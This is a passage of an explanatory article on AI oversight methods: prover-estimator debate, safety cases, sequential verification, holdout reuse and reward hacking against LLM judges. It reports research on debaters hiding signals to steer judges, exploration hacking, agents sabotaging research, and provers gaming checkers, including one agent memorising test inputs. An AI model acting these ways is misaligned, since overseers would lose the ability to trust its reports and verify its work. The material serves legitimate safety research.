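The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each step. With two splits and ρ = 4, they are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose Alice's claim is true but Bob gives it a probability of zero, which saves him the opening payment of 1/64. To keep his probabilities consistent, he must be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim, and then by at least 1/16 on one below it. Alice follows the largest error down to the judge, and Bob pays at least 1/16, four times what he saved.

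If each claim needs all ten of its subclaims but the stakes still assume ρ = 4, Bob needs errors of only 0.1 and then 0.01. He loses 0.01 at the end, less than the 1/64 (about 0.016) he saved, so he gains by denying a true claim. He gave the same figures, 90% and 99%, when the argument did contain a hidden falsehood. If the stakes assumed ρ = 10, Alice would win again, but the protocol would lose its advantage over ordinary debate.

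The main theorem in the first preprint, from June 2025, contained an error in its definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it and also changes the scoring rules, so older summaries describe a somewhat different game.

### How the cost grows

If Bob has to guess where the flaw is in ordinary recursive debate, he finds a single one about once in q^d debates. In prover-estimator debate, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. For ten subclaims per split, that gives:

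| Splits | Argument with ρ = 4 | Argument that needs all ten subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 100,000 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 10 billion |

Bob's work grows much faster with q. In the proof, he lists a probability for each of the 2^q combinations, and the bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3q). This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is of interest only if q is small.

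The bound also grows as 1/η², and η has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), because a larger η would hide the difference between an honest Alice and a dishonest one. Bob's work therefore grows roughly as ρ^(2d), while the full argument tree has q^d parts. By these bounds, the protocol takes less work than writing out the whole tree only if ρ² is less than q. With ρ = 4, each split would need at least 17 subclaims, which would make 2^(3q) more than two quadrillion. A trained model might need to do far less work than the Bob constructed in the proof, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

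A second theorem applies once training reaches a point where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, given that Alice commits first and Bob responds. To approach this state, the authors recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. If nearly all the questions have suitable arguments, Alice then answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of them correctly. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five splits, at most about one question in 410,000 may lack a stable argument, and the same limit applies separately to questions with subclaims Alice can't answer. If the conditions fail badly, her average reward falls below a known threshold, so developers could see that training hadn't worked.

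### Barnes's objection

In her comments on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem. She had always seen the problem as a failure of completeness. A judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to then accept the honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples.

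The case with ten necessary subclaims supports her, since Bob gives the same figures whether or not there is a flaw. AISI researcher Jacob Pfau suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should still find the result significant, because they might not have realized the problem could be confined to completeness.

Irving agreed with Barnes's general assessment. Barnes later wrote that an honest argument must be both stable and compact, and that these goals are in tension. Irving added that Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims. Without that condition, one could rewrite any question as a polynomial, much as in the low-degree oracle protocol, and treat its values at different points as independent evidence. The argument would become stable, but Alice might be unable to calculate those values.

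Independent evidence can also make an argument stable. John von Neumann showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by taking majority votes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to pieces of evidence. But the protocol doesn't check that the pieces are independent. If ten studies all rely on the same faulty dataset, a vote among them could support a false conclusion. The method's safety, as well as its usefulness, therefore depends on the evidence being independent, which somebody has to verify separately.

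Barnes thought her physics debaters might have missed more stable arguments that drew on several independent lines of evidence. She expected this approach to fail in some other cases, such as when a model has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translated texts.

Pfau proposed a test in which two debaters can see a textbook proof but the judge can't. They argue about whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could present a correct proof that isn't the one in the book, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook author would naturally choose. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence for that.

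### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, four AISI researchers work out what else a developer would have to show before relying on this protocol. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the data center.

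The argument that this is safe rests on four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well answer correctly nearly all the time.
- Continued training keeps the agent's error rate from rising while it is in use.
- The errors that remain can't add up to unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward, because training then can't reinforce them. The paper calls this exploration hacking and has no way yet to rule it out. The second claim requires stable arguments, but the paper gives no evidence of stability. It notes that a question without stable arguments would only go unanswered, which is safe but not useful if it happens often.

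Prover-estimator debate also allows the iceberg trick, because the human judge sees only a single small claim at the end and may never notice that a word has changed meaning. Cross-examination prevents this, and the authors hope that a future protocol will combine the two. They do not think their sketch can support a strong safety case yet.

### An attempt to train the debaters

Hannah Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice split the claim that a particular answer was correct into parts, Bob gave a probability for each part, and Alice chose which part to continue with. Two commercial AI models stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

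Both debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained for up to 100 rounds. Bob trained every round to bring his probabilities closer to the judge's answers, while Alice trained with reinforcement learning every fifth round.

Neither Alice nor Bob improved much with training. Bob's errors no longer reached some of the worst peaks seen without training, but they still fluctuated, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward remained mostly negative, and her behavior hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though he could read the passage.

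Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into uninformative play and argue that it results from a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. That is hard to establish because, as they acknowledge, the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the training did not directly reward sensible ways of splitting a claim. Alice also received at most 20 updates in 100 rounds, so her lack of change may be weak evidence about the incentives.

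The experiment shows that, at least in models this small, the abilities the theory requires don't appear just because the scoring rewards them. It doesn't test the theorem's soundness, because nobody in it built an obfuscated argument, or its completeness, which requires an Alice who can split a claim sensibly and answer the parts. Guan and Hou suggest first making the judge's answers consistent, then training Bob on his own until his probabilities are reliable, and only later training Alice and Bob together.

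### Passing every check and still steering the judge

A debater who gives the right answer and survives every challenge still has choices about what to say. Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which it is. She also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, though nobody has asked her about the cause. She can favor evidence that suggests poor maintenance without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes this freedom in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice predicts probabilities.

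The simplest example is a search. Alice has to find a marked entry in a long list, and any marked entry is a correct answer. If she looks a little more often in the first half to signal "yes" and in the second half to signal "no", her answers are all correct but also carry a message.

In the debate itself, Alice can signal "yes" or "no" by shifting every probability she reports slightly up or down. Bob can't object to very small differences, because his own estimates come from samples and are never exact. When K is 1, a shift of just under 1/2,400 keeps Alice's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. The amount the judge could learn grows with the length of the debate and the square of the shift. Ignoring constant factors, about six million steps with uncertain outcomes would be enough to reveal a single yes-or-no secret. When K is larger, Alice can reveal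 less this way, because the debate tolerates only smaller errors.

These are theorems, and nobody has yet shown a trained debater doing it. They also measure how much the record reveals, not whether a human judge would notice or believe the message.

Debate can also reveal information that both sides would like to keep private. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that for some computations, any debate that works lets the judge or the opposing debater recover the honest debater's confidential data, even if everyone follows the rules. For example, a judge who asks a laboratory whether a secret molecule is toxic must know what the molecule is and tell the laboratory. They show that the data can stay hidden if the laboratory, or whoever else answers the questions, cryptographically signs each answer, but everyone then has to trust the signer.

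To limit Alice's hidden signals, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a whole stretch of the debate as well as a single step. The judge averages the differences between Alice's probabilities and human answers, letting errors in opposite directions cancel. Over 10,000 steps, this catches a steady shift of 1/15,000 when K is 1. If Alice shifts her probabilities by at least that much, she wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

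The judge has to check every step in the stretch, which gives up part of the saving debate was meant to provide. Alice could also keep the average near zero by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a prearranged pattern, and Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the steady shift.

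## Deciding when enough checks have been passed

A debate ends when the judge rules on the last disputed claim, but a verifier who questions a single prover has to decide for herself when to stop. One failed check shows the conference organizer that the schedule has a conflict, but a run of random checks can all pass even when there is a conflict.

Zhang and colleagues give a stopping rule for a single review of one fixed claim, based on each check's false-pass rate, which is the highest chance that the check passes when the claim is false. If a schedule has 20 requirements and a false schedule may break only one of them, checking one requirement at random has a false-pass rate of 19/20, or 95%. The organizer keeps a running number called the evidence, which starts at 1.

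1. Before each check, she fixes its false-pass rate.
2. If the check passes, she multiplies the evidence by one over that rate. A rate of 95% raises the evidence by about 5%, and a rate of 50% doubles it.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim and the review ends.
4. She accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For δ = 0.05 the threshold is 20.
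5. If she runs out of time first, she rejects.

When every check has the same rate, this amounts to requiring a fixed number of passes in a row. The running number is more useful when the checks differ. Suppose the organizer has software that tests a random half of the requirements. A single broken requirement has a 50% chance of being in that half, so each pass doubles the evidence. Four such passes bring the running number to 16, and five passes on single requirements then take it past 20. She can choose which kind of check to run next.

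### Why adapting does not help the prover

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) treats evidence of this kind as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets all their money on each check passing. If a false claim passes each check at most 95% of the time, each dollar bet returns about $1.05 when the check passes and nothing when it fails. The gambler therefore gets back at most $1 per dollar on average when the claim is false.

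Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. If more than one false claim in 20 got that far, the average winnings would be more than $1, which these bets don't allow. So a false claim reaches $20 at most 5% of the time, a result known as Ville's inequality.

The argument still works when the prover uses all the earlier questions to shape its next answer, as long as each check has at most its stated chance of passing a false claim, given everything that happened before it. The schedule review meets this condition because the organizer draws each requirement afresh and the recorded times can't change. She may also stop whenever she likes, since no rule for when to stop makes such bets profitable.

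Ordinary significance tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, so they do not allow a verifier to look at the results so far and then decide whether to continue. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows that the same problem arises when an AI system keeps revising its output until a checker gives it a good score, because each round gives a bad output another chance to pass.

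### How many checks a schedule needs

With 20 requirements and a false-pass rate of 95%, the evidence is 19.6 after 58 passes and 20.6 after 59. The organizer therefore needs 59 passed checks, although she could be certain after reading all 20 requirements once. Most of the 59 checks are repeats, and they cover 19 different requirements on average. If she never drew the same requirement twice, 19 checks would be enough, one fewer than reading the whole list.

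Random checking saves work when a false claim has to break many requirements, as it does in a robust computation. If every false schedule broke at least four of the 20 requirements, it would pass a random check at most 80% of the time. Each pass would then multiply the evidence for the schedule by at least 1.25, and 14 passes would bring it to at least 22.7.

In a ballot comparison audit of an election, officials draw random ballots and compare each with the machine's record of it. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites an estimate that Connecticut, where voters cast 1.7 million ballots in 2024, would need to check about 1,200 ballots at a margin of 1% and a 5% risk of confirming the wrong winner. This small sample is enough because a wrong result with that margin would require at least 8,500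 misrecorded ballots. Halving the margin roughly doubles the number to check. The 5% risk limit also depends on knowing how many ballots each batch holds, and errors in those counts can invalidate it if they are about as large as the margin.

### What the checks cost a true claim

Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose the organizer makes no mistakes, but an honest model cites the wrong record 1% of the time. A true schedule then passes each check with 99% probability.

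| Requirements a false schedule must break | False-pass rate | Passed checks needed | Chance that a true schedule passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 95% | 59 | 55% |
| 2 of 20 | 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 4 of 20 | 80% | 14 | 87% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 5 | 95% |

To accept at least 80% of true schedules, she can run no more than 22 checks, so a review of 14 is acceptable but one of 59 is too long. With 59 checks, a true schedule would have to pass each one about 99.6% of the time to meet the 80% target.

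Her own mistakes make this worse. If she carries out each check correctly with probability c, whatever the model says, a false-pass rate of q rises to 1 − c(1 − q). With c = 0.9, the 95% rate becomes 95.5%, and the number of passes she needs rises only slightly, to 66. But if each of her mistakes makes a true schedule fail, a true schedule has about a one in a thousand chance of passing all 66 checks.

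Stronger checks help both kinds of claim. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. A person can redo the whole multiplication, or multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results match. The random test passes a wrong product at most half the time. Under their assumed reliability figures, redoing the multiplication accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five random tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. The researchers wanted to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones, and five is the only number of random tests that meets both targets. However, they chose the reliability figures for illustration, and halving the assumed mental load of the full multiplication would let it meet both targets too.

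An evidence value of 20 does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose only one in ten of the model's schedules is free of conflicts. In the version with 59 checks, the organizer would accept about 5% of the schedules with conflicts and 55% of those without, so about 44% of the schedules she accepted would have conflicts.

A rejection may not mean much either, because she also rejects when time runs out. With 100 requirements and time for 20 checks, she would reject every schedule, true or false. Election officials have a better fallback, which is to do a full hand count when an audit can't confirm the reported result (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026, *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*). An organizer who is short of evidence could likewise read the whole list.

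### Which questions count as evidence

A question provides evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the prover answers. Asking the model to explain an entry uses up one of the organizer's rounds and may help her decide where to look, but the answer doesn't change the evidence.

A follow-up question about something suspicious is harder to classify. If two sessions in a schedule look suspiciously close, comparing their times may expose a conflict. If there is no conflict, the verifier can't say how likely a false schedule was to fail that comparison, and the model's earlier answers may have steered her toward it.

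Zhang and colleagues let her mix the two kinds of question. Each round has a preset probability that she asks about a random requirement, and otherwise she follows her suspicions. The model receives only the question, so it can't give honest answers only to the random ones. Every pass then counts as the same small amount of evidence, based on the random questions alone. In their example, the list has 100 requirements and the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly. She needs 332 passed checks if every question is random, and 1,663 if only a fifth are.

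### When the prover changes the claim

Suppose the 59th check finds that Lee's keynote and panel overlap, and the model moves the panel to 11:00. The 58 earlier checks were passed by the old schedule, so the panel may now clash with a session that had no conflict when the organizer checked it.

If she kept the evidence at 19.6, the new schedule would need to pass only one more check, and a schedule with a single conflict would pass it 95% of the time. She therefore has to make a new list of requirements and start again with no passed checks and the evidence at 1.

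Starting again with each new version protects each review separately, but every version still has its own 5% chance of being wrongly accepted. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) also treats each revised proposal as a new hypothesis, but spreads one error budget over all the rounds. Its method limits the expected share of false proposals among those accepted.

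### Trials with language models in both roles

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tried a looser kind of review, which they call prover–verifier deliberation. One language model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest subclaim. The exchange can last up to 12 turns. The prover may change its answer, but only answers it never changed count as accepted here.

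The trials used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test. Zhang and colleagues later sorted the results by whether the prover's first answer was right.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
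| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, the Claude and GPT verifiers accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro made too few mistakes to show how well its verifier caught them. On the harder test, Haiku accepted a slightly larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, though this difference could be due to chance. Only 24 of the 158 answers it accepted were right. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that it challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all.

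Asking Sonnet each question eight times and keeping only unanimous answers is simpler and did about as well on GPQA Diamond. The answers it kept were 92% accurate and covered 72% of the questions, compared with 84% and 77% for the answers accepted in another run of the two Claude models. It took more than twice as many model calls. The two methods caught different mistakes, though. Haiku rejected eight of the 12 wrong answers that Sonnet had given all eight times.

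The provers in these trials defended what they took to be the right answer. Zhang and colleagues also ran tests with the same two Claude models in which Sonnet saw the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. Haiku accepted 6% and 9% of these wrong answers in the two versions, compared with 15% of Sonnet's sincere mistakes. This is probably because the sincere mistakes came on hard questions, where Haiku was also weak, while the deliberate ones covered the whole set. A verifier that catches most planted errors may therefore catch fewer of a prover's sincere mistakes.

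None of these trials tested the acceptance rule, because the verifier had no prescribed checks or threshold and could accept without asking anything. In one run, Haiku's reviews averaged 1.7 rounds. Two checks can bring the evidence to 20 only if each has a false-pass rate of 22% or less, and nobody has shown that Haiku's questions have a rate that low.

No humans took part either, so the results don't show how reliably people would carry out such checks or how soon they would tire. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would give people the same claims and total time in three formats: one complete check, small checks with all the evidence supplied, and small checks with evidence on request.

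### Where the false-pass rate comes from

The theorem takes the false-pass rate as given, so anyone who uses the rule has to justify a rate for their task. For the schedule, the rate comes from a random draw on a complete list, and for the matrix product it comes from algebra. Zhang and colleagues offer no method for finding the rate in free-form conversation. A verifier's average accuracy on past questions is not enough, because a prover can look for questions the verifier often gets wrong.

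Cho and Sun estimate their error rates from data. They collect wrong outputs that received high scores and measure how far each new score stands out from theirs. This assumes that, on tasks the system can't solve, its outputs score no better than the collected failures. Small departures from that assumption build up over a long review. If the evidence can at most double in each round and the scores are off by 1%, their bound on false release rises from 5% to 6.6% over 14 rounds and to 16% over 59.

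A wrong assumption about the task can do more damage. If the organizer stops after 14 checks because she believes any false schedule must break four requirements, a schedule that breaks only one will pass 49% of the time.

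## Limiting what each verdict gives away

The rule for accepting a claim covers a single review, but a rejected prover can usually submit another claim. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts each false claim 1% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it accepts at least one false claim is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, after 100 attempts, and 95% after 300.

This prover keeps trying without learning from the rejections. How much it could learn from them depends on what the checker tells it.

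### What a prover learns from each reply

Suppose the schedule of a large conference must meet 1,000 requirements. The organizer picks 990 of them at random, writes an automated test for each, and runs the same tests on every schedule. The model knows the requirements but not which ten have no test, so a schedule that violates one requirement has a 1% chance of passing.

A cheating model can move the conflict to a different requirement after every rejection. Since it never repeats a failed guess, it gets a schedule through within 100 attempts 65% of the time, barely more often than blind guessing would. The acceptance helps it far more than the rejections did, because it reveals a requirement that nobody tests, and every later schedule that breaks only that requirement will pass.

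Reasons can give away even more. If the program lists every failure it finds, the model can submit a schedule that breaks all 1,000 requirements. If the reply lists only 990 of them, a second schedule that breaks just the other ten is certain to pass.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) bound this kind of gain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by counting the different series of replies a prover might receive. Suppose any false claim written in advance passes the hidden tests with probability at most β. If N series of replies are possible, the prover has at most N possible next claims, and the chance that its next claim is false and still passes is at most Nβ.

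A prover that has seen only bare rejections could have written its list of attempts in advance, so the probability that any of 100 attempts succeeds is at most 100β. But if up to three of 99 earlier claims may have passed, the number of possible reply histories, N, is 161,800. If every rejection comes with one of 20 stock reasons, N reaches 3.2 million after five rejections. These counts are upper limits, and most replies help a cheater less than they allow.

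### Reusing a hidden test set

Data scientists have the same problem when they score many programs on one set of held-back examples. In competitions on the website Kaggle, participants submit a program, see its score on a fixed test set, and submit an improved version. At the end, the organizers score the best entries on unused data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) reports that comparing the two scores often reveals that programs had adapted to the reused test set.

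In their model, each question asks for an average over a whole population, such as the share of cases a program gets right. The verifier has only a random sample of n cases and wants every answer to be within α of the truth. If all the questions are fixed before anyone draws the sample, the chance that a given answer is off by more than α shrinks exponentially with n, so the verifier can use the same sample to answer an enormous number of questions.

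This no longer holds if the questions depend on earlier answers. Each exact answer reveals a little about which cases are in the sample. After enough answers, the questioner can work out most of the sample and ask about a pattern that exists only there.

Adding a small random error to every answer makes individual cases harder to detect. This technique comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives these rates, which omit constant and logarithmic factors, so the last column is only a rough guide.

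| How the verifier handles k questions | Sample needed | Questions possible with n = 10,000 and α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact answers | log k / α² | more than 10^43 |
| Chosen one at a time, exact answers | k / α² | about 100 |
| Chosen one at a time, noisy answers | √k / α² | about 10,000 |

An experiment by Dwork and colleagues shows how little adaptation it takes to make a held-back test misleading. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-back cases, each with 10,000 random attributes, and labeled every case by a coin toss, so no program can predict the labels more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label on both sets, which about 500 do by luck. Each of these predicts the right label in only about 50.6% of the held-back cases, but a program that combined 500 of them scored over 63% on those cases and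 50% on fresh data.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, gives coarser answers. It compares a program's average on the training data with its average on the held-back data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-back average with some noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The method can answer exponentially many questions as long as the number that expose a discrepancy stays below roughly n². It prevented the false 63% score, and it still let the analyst find a good program when 20 attributes did predict the label. But its answers could be off by up to four percentage points, and the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

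No practical method can do much better than adding noise to the answers against every possible questioner. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method stays accurate for slightly more than n³ adaptively chosen questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which noisy answers nearly reach.

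In both proofs, the questioner recovers the hidden cases using a code designed to trace pirated films and software. The proofs rely on a standard cryptographic assumption, and on each case having too many attributes for a sample to cover every combination. They also assume that the questioner has full knowledge of the population. An ordinary analyst is unlikely to do this, but a strong prover trying to get a false claim accepted might.

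### When the checker makes no mistakes

If a checker never passes a false claim, the prover can try any number of times and read every error message. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five language models to prove that pairs of short programs behave identically. Each model worked on 200 pairs, and a checker tested every step of its proofs using a logic solver.

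Without feedback, 56.4% of the proofs were correct. When the checker pointed out problems and the models could revise their proofs up to twice, the figure rose to 79.7%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 improved from 54.5% to 97.5%. Some of the improvement came from fixing the format, since the checker had initially been unable to read 126 of the 303 proofs that passed only after revision.

Every pair in the study was equivalent, so the results show how feedback helps an honest prover but don't test the checker on false claims. The checker is also exact only up to a fixed number of iterations of each loop, so it could pass two programs that first differ after that.

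The models were less reliable as checkers. When Wang and colleagues showed the models individual claims from the models' own proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 that the solver had refuted, or 6.6%. If a checker made mistakes independently at that rate, ten attempts would get a false claim past it about half the time.

### Revising against a judge's opinion

A language model acting as a judge makes correlated mistakes because it tends to favor certain kinds of answers. A prover that revises after each score can drift toward those answers without any training.

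In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of college application essays. The author rewrote each essay five times in response to the judge's comments. The judge's scores climbed well above those of human readers using the same scoring guide, and the human scores fell in the last round. When a copy of the judge saw each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge's scores and the human scores was smaller with GPT-4, a stronger model.

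Newer systems can make real improvements this way, though the judge may still overrate the gains. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) started with 30 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected or barely accepted. An AI scientist revised each paper five times, running new experiments in response to reviews, which mostly came from an AI reviewer. That reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revisions. The average from a second AI reviewer, whose comments the AI scientist never saw, rose less, from 5.50 to 6.15.

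Even the smaller gain may be partly luck, because both figures use each paper's highest-scoring version, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually above average even if nothing has improved. The AI scientist dealt with 128 of 150 complaints about experiments and presentation but only 2 of 18 about novelty or significance. No human reviewers scored the revised papers.

In other cases the score rises but the work doesn't improve at all. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system that finds defects and explains them to a model acting as judge. After an automatic rewrite of the system's instructions, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the defects it reported were no more likely to be real. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) explains that the new instructions made the system surround every explanation with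 standard phrases full of the judge's preferred terms. The instructions applied to every later case, so the system had to find this wording only once.

The judge's developers had also tuned it on too little data. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that repeatedly revising a paper without changing its science could raise AI reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10.

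### What precautions cost an honest prover

The simplest precaution is to return only "pass" or "fail", but an honest prover then has to guess what to fix. In Vats and colleagues' study, papers improved much less when the AI scientist revised them without seeing any reviews. The conference organizer could compromise by naming one failed requirement, picked at random. A cheating model learns no more from this than from having a schedule with one conflict rejected without explanation. But an honest model whose schedule has five conflicts might need five rejections to learn about them all.

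She could also explain failures freely on a set of practice tests but base her decision on separate tests whose failures she never explains. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores on visible and hidden tests can differ. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, and hid tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, and more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap for the agents.

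Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as gaming. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, but some of the other programs may have failed because combining features is harder. An honest prover may therefore pass every practice test and still not know why it was rejected.

Hidden tests also become less reliable with reuse unless the verifier replaces them, and fresh ones are expensive. If she divides 10,000 test cases among 100 attempts, each attempt gets 100 cases, and the margin of error grows from about one percentage point to ten. A program that is right 75% of the time would then fall short of a 70% pass mark in about one attempt in ten, whereas it would almost never do so if tested on all 10,000 cases.

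Limiting the number of attempts hurts provers that improve by trial and error. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) consider a model that must get a program through four stages of checking and passes its current stage with probability δ on each try. It needs 4/δ tries on average, or about 13 if δ is 0.3. It would then fail 65% of the time if limited to 10 tries, and about 11% if limited to 20. The paper's 90,000 simulated trials agree with the formula but also assume a constant δ, whereas a real model may get stuck on one error. A limit is also of little use if a rejected prover can return under another name or pass what it learned to a copy of itself.

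Rotating judges makes it harder to exploit the habits of any one of them. A fresh conversation with the same model is the simplest version, and it removed most of the inflation in Pan and colleagues' essays. It may not be enough in general. Vats and colleagues' reviewer had no memory of earlier drafts, but its scores still rose more than the outside reviewer's. Different models may also share habits. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Judges from other model families can also accept the same errors as the original judge, as *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found for models trained against a judge. A new judge may also object to changes that an honest prover made at the last judge's request.

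The organizer can instead allow many attempts and count all of them when she sets the acceptance threshold. If she draws new requirements for every review and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting any false schedule in 100 attempts, she can allow only a 0.05% chance of accepting one in each attempt. The evidence then has to reach 2,000 instead of 20. In the earlier example with 20 requirements, a schedule would need to pass 149 checks instead of 59. A true schedule from a model that cites the wrong record 1% of the time would pass them all only 22% of the time, down from 55%.

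She could make this easier for provers that succeed early by dividing the 5% unequally. The first attempt gets half of it, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and attempt i gets 1/(i(i + 1)). The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. A first attempt must then pass 72 checks, a third 107 and a tenth 151, so the review gets longer each time an honest prover uses feedback to try again.

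## What happens when models are trained against a judge

A prover that submits 100 claims gets 100 verdicts to learn from, while a model in training may get many thousands. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a judge scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge can be another language model, which lets developers train models on tasks that have no answer key.

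Developers often keep the judge fixed during training. If that judge tends to score confident answers higher, training will make the model more confident, whether or not its answers improve. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the judge's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

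### Measuring reward hacking

To detect reward hacking, researchers use problems whose answers they know and hide those answers from the judge. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training, but the judge's verdicts change:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All answers accepted (the model's reward) | 69% | 96% |
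| Verdicts that are correct | 87% | 72% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The reward has risen by 27 points, although the model solves no more problems than before. The late judge is still right 72% of the time, but a judge that accepted everything would be right 70% of the time.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, shows the problem more clearly. It is 1 if the verdicts match the truth perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. If the judge accepts A right answers and C wrong ones, and rejects B wrong answers and D right ones, then

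MCC = (AB − CD) / √((A + C)(A + D)(B + C)(B + D)).

The MCC also falls if a critic talks the judge into rejecting right answers.

### Google DeepMind's training experiment

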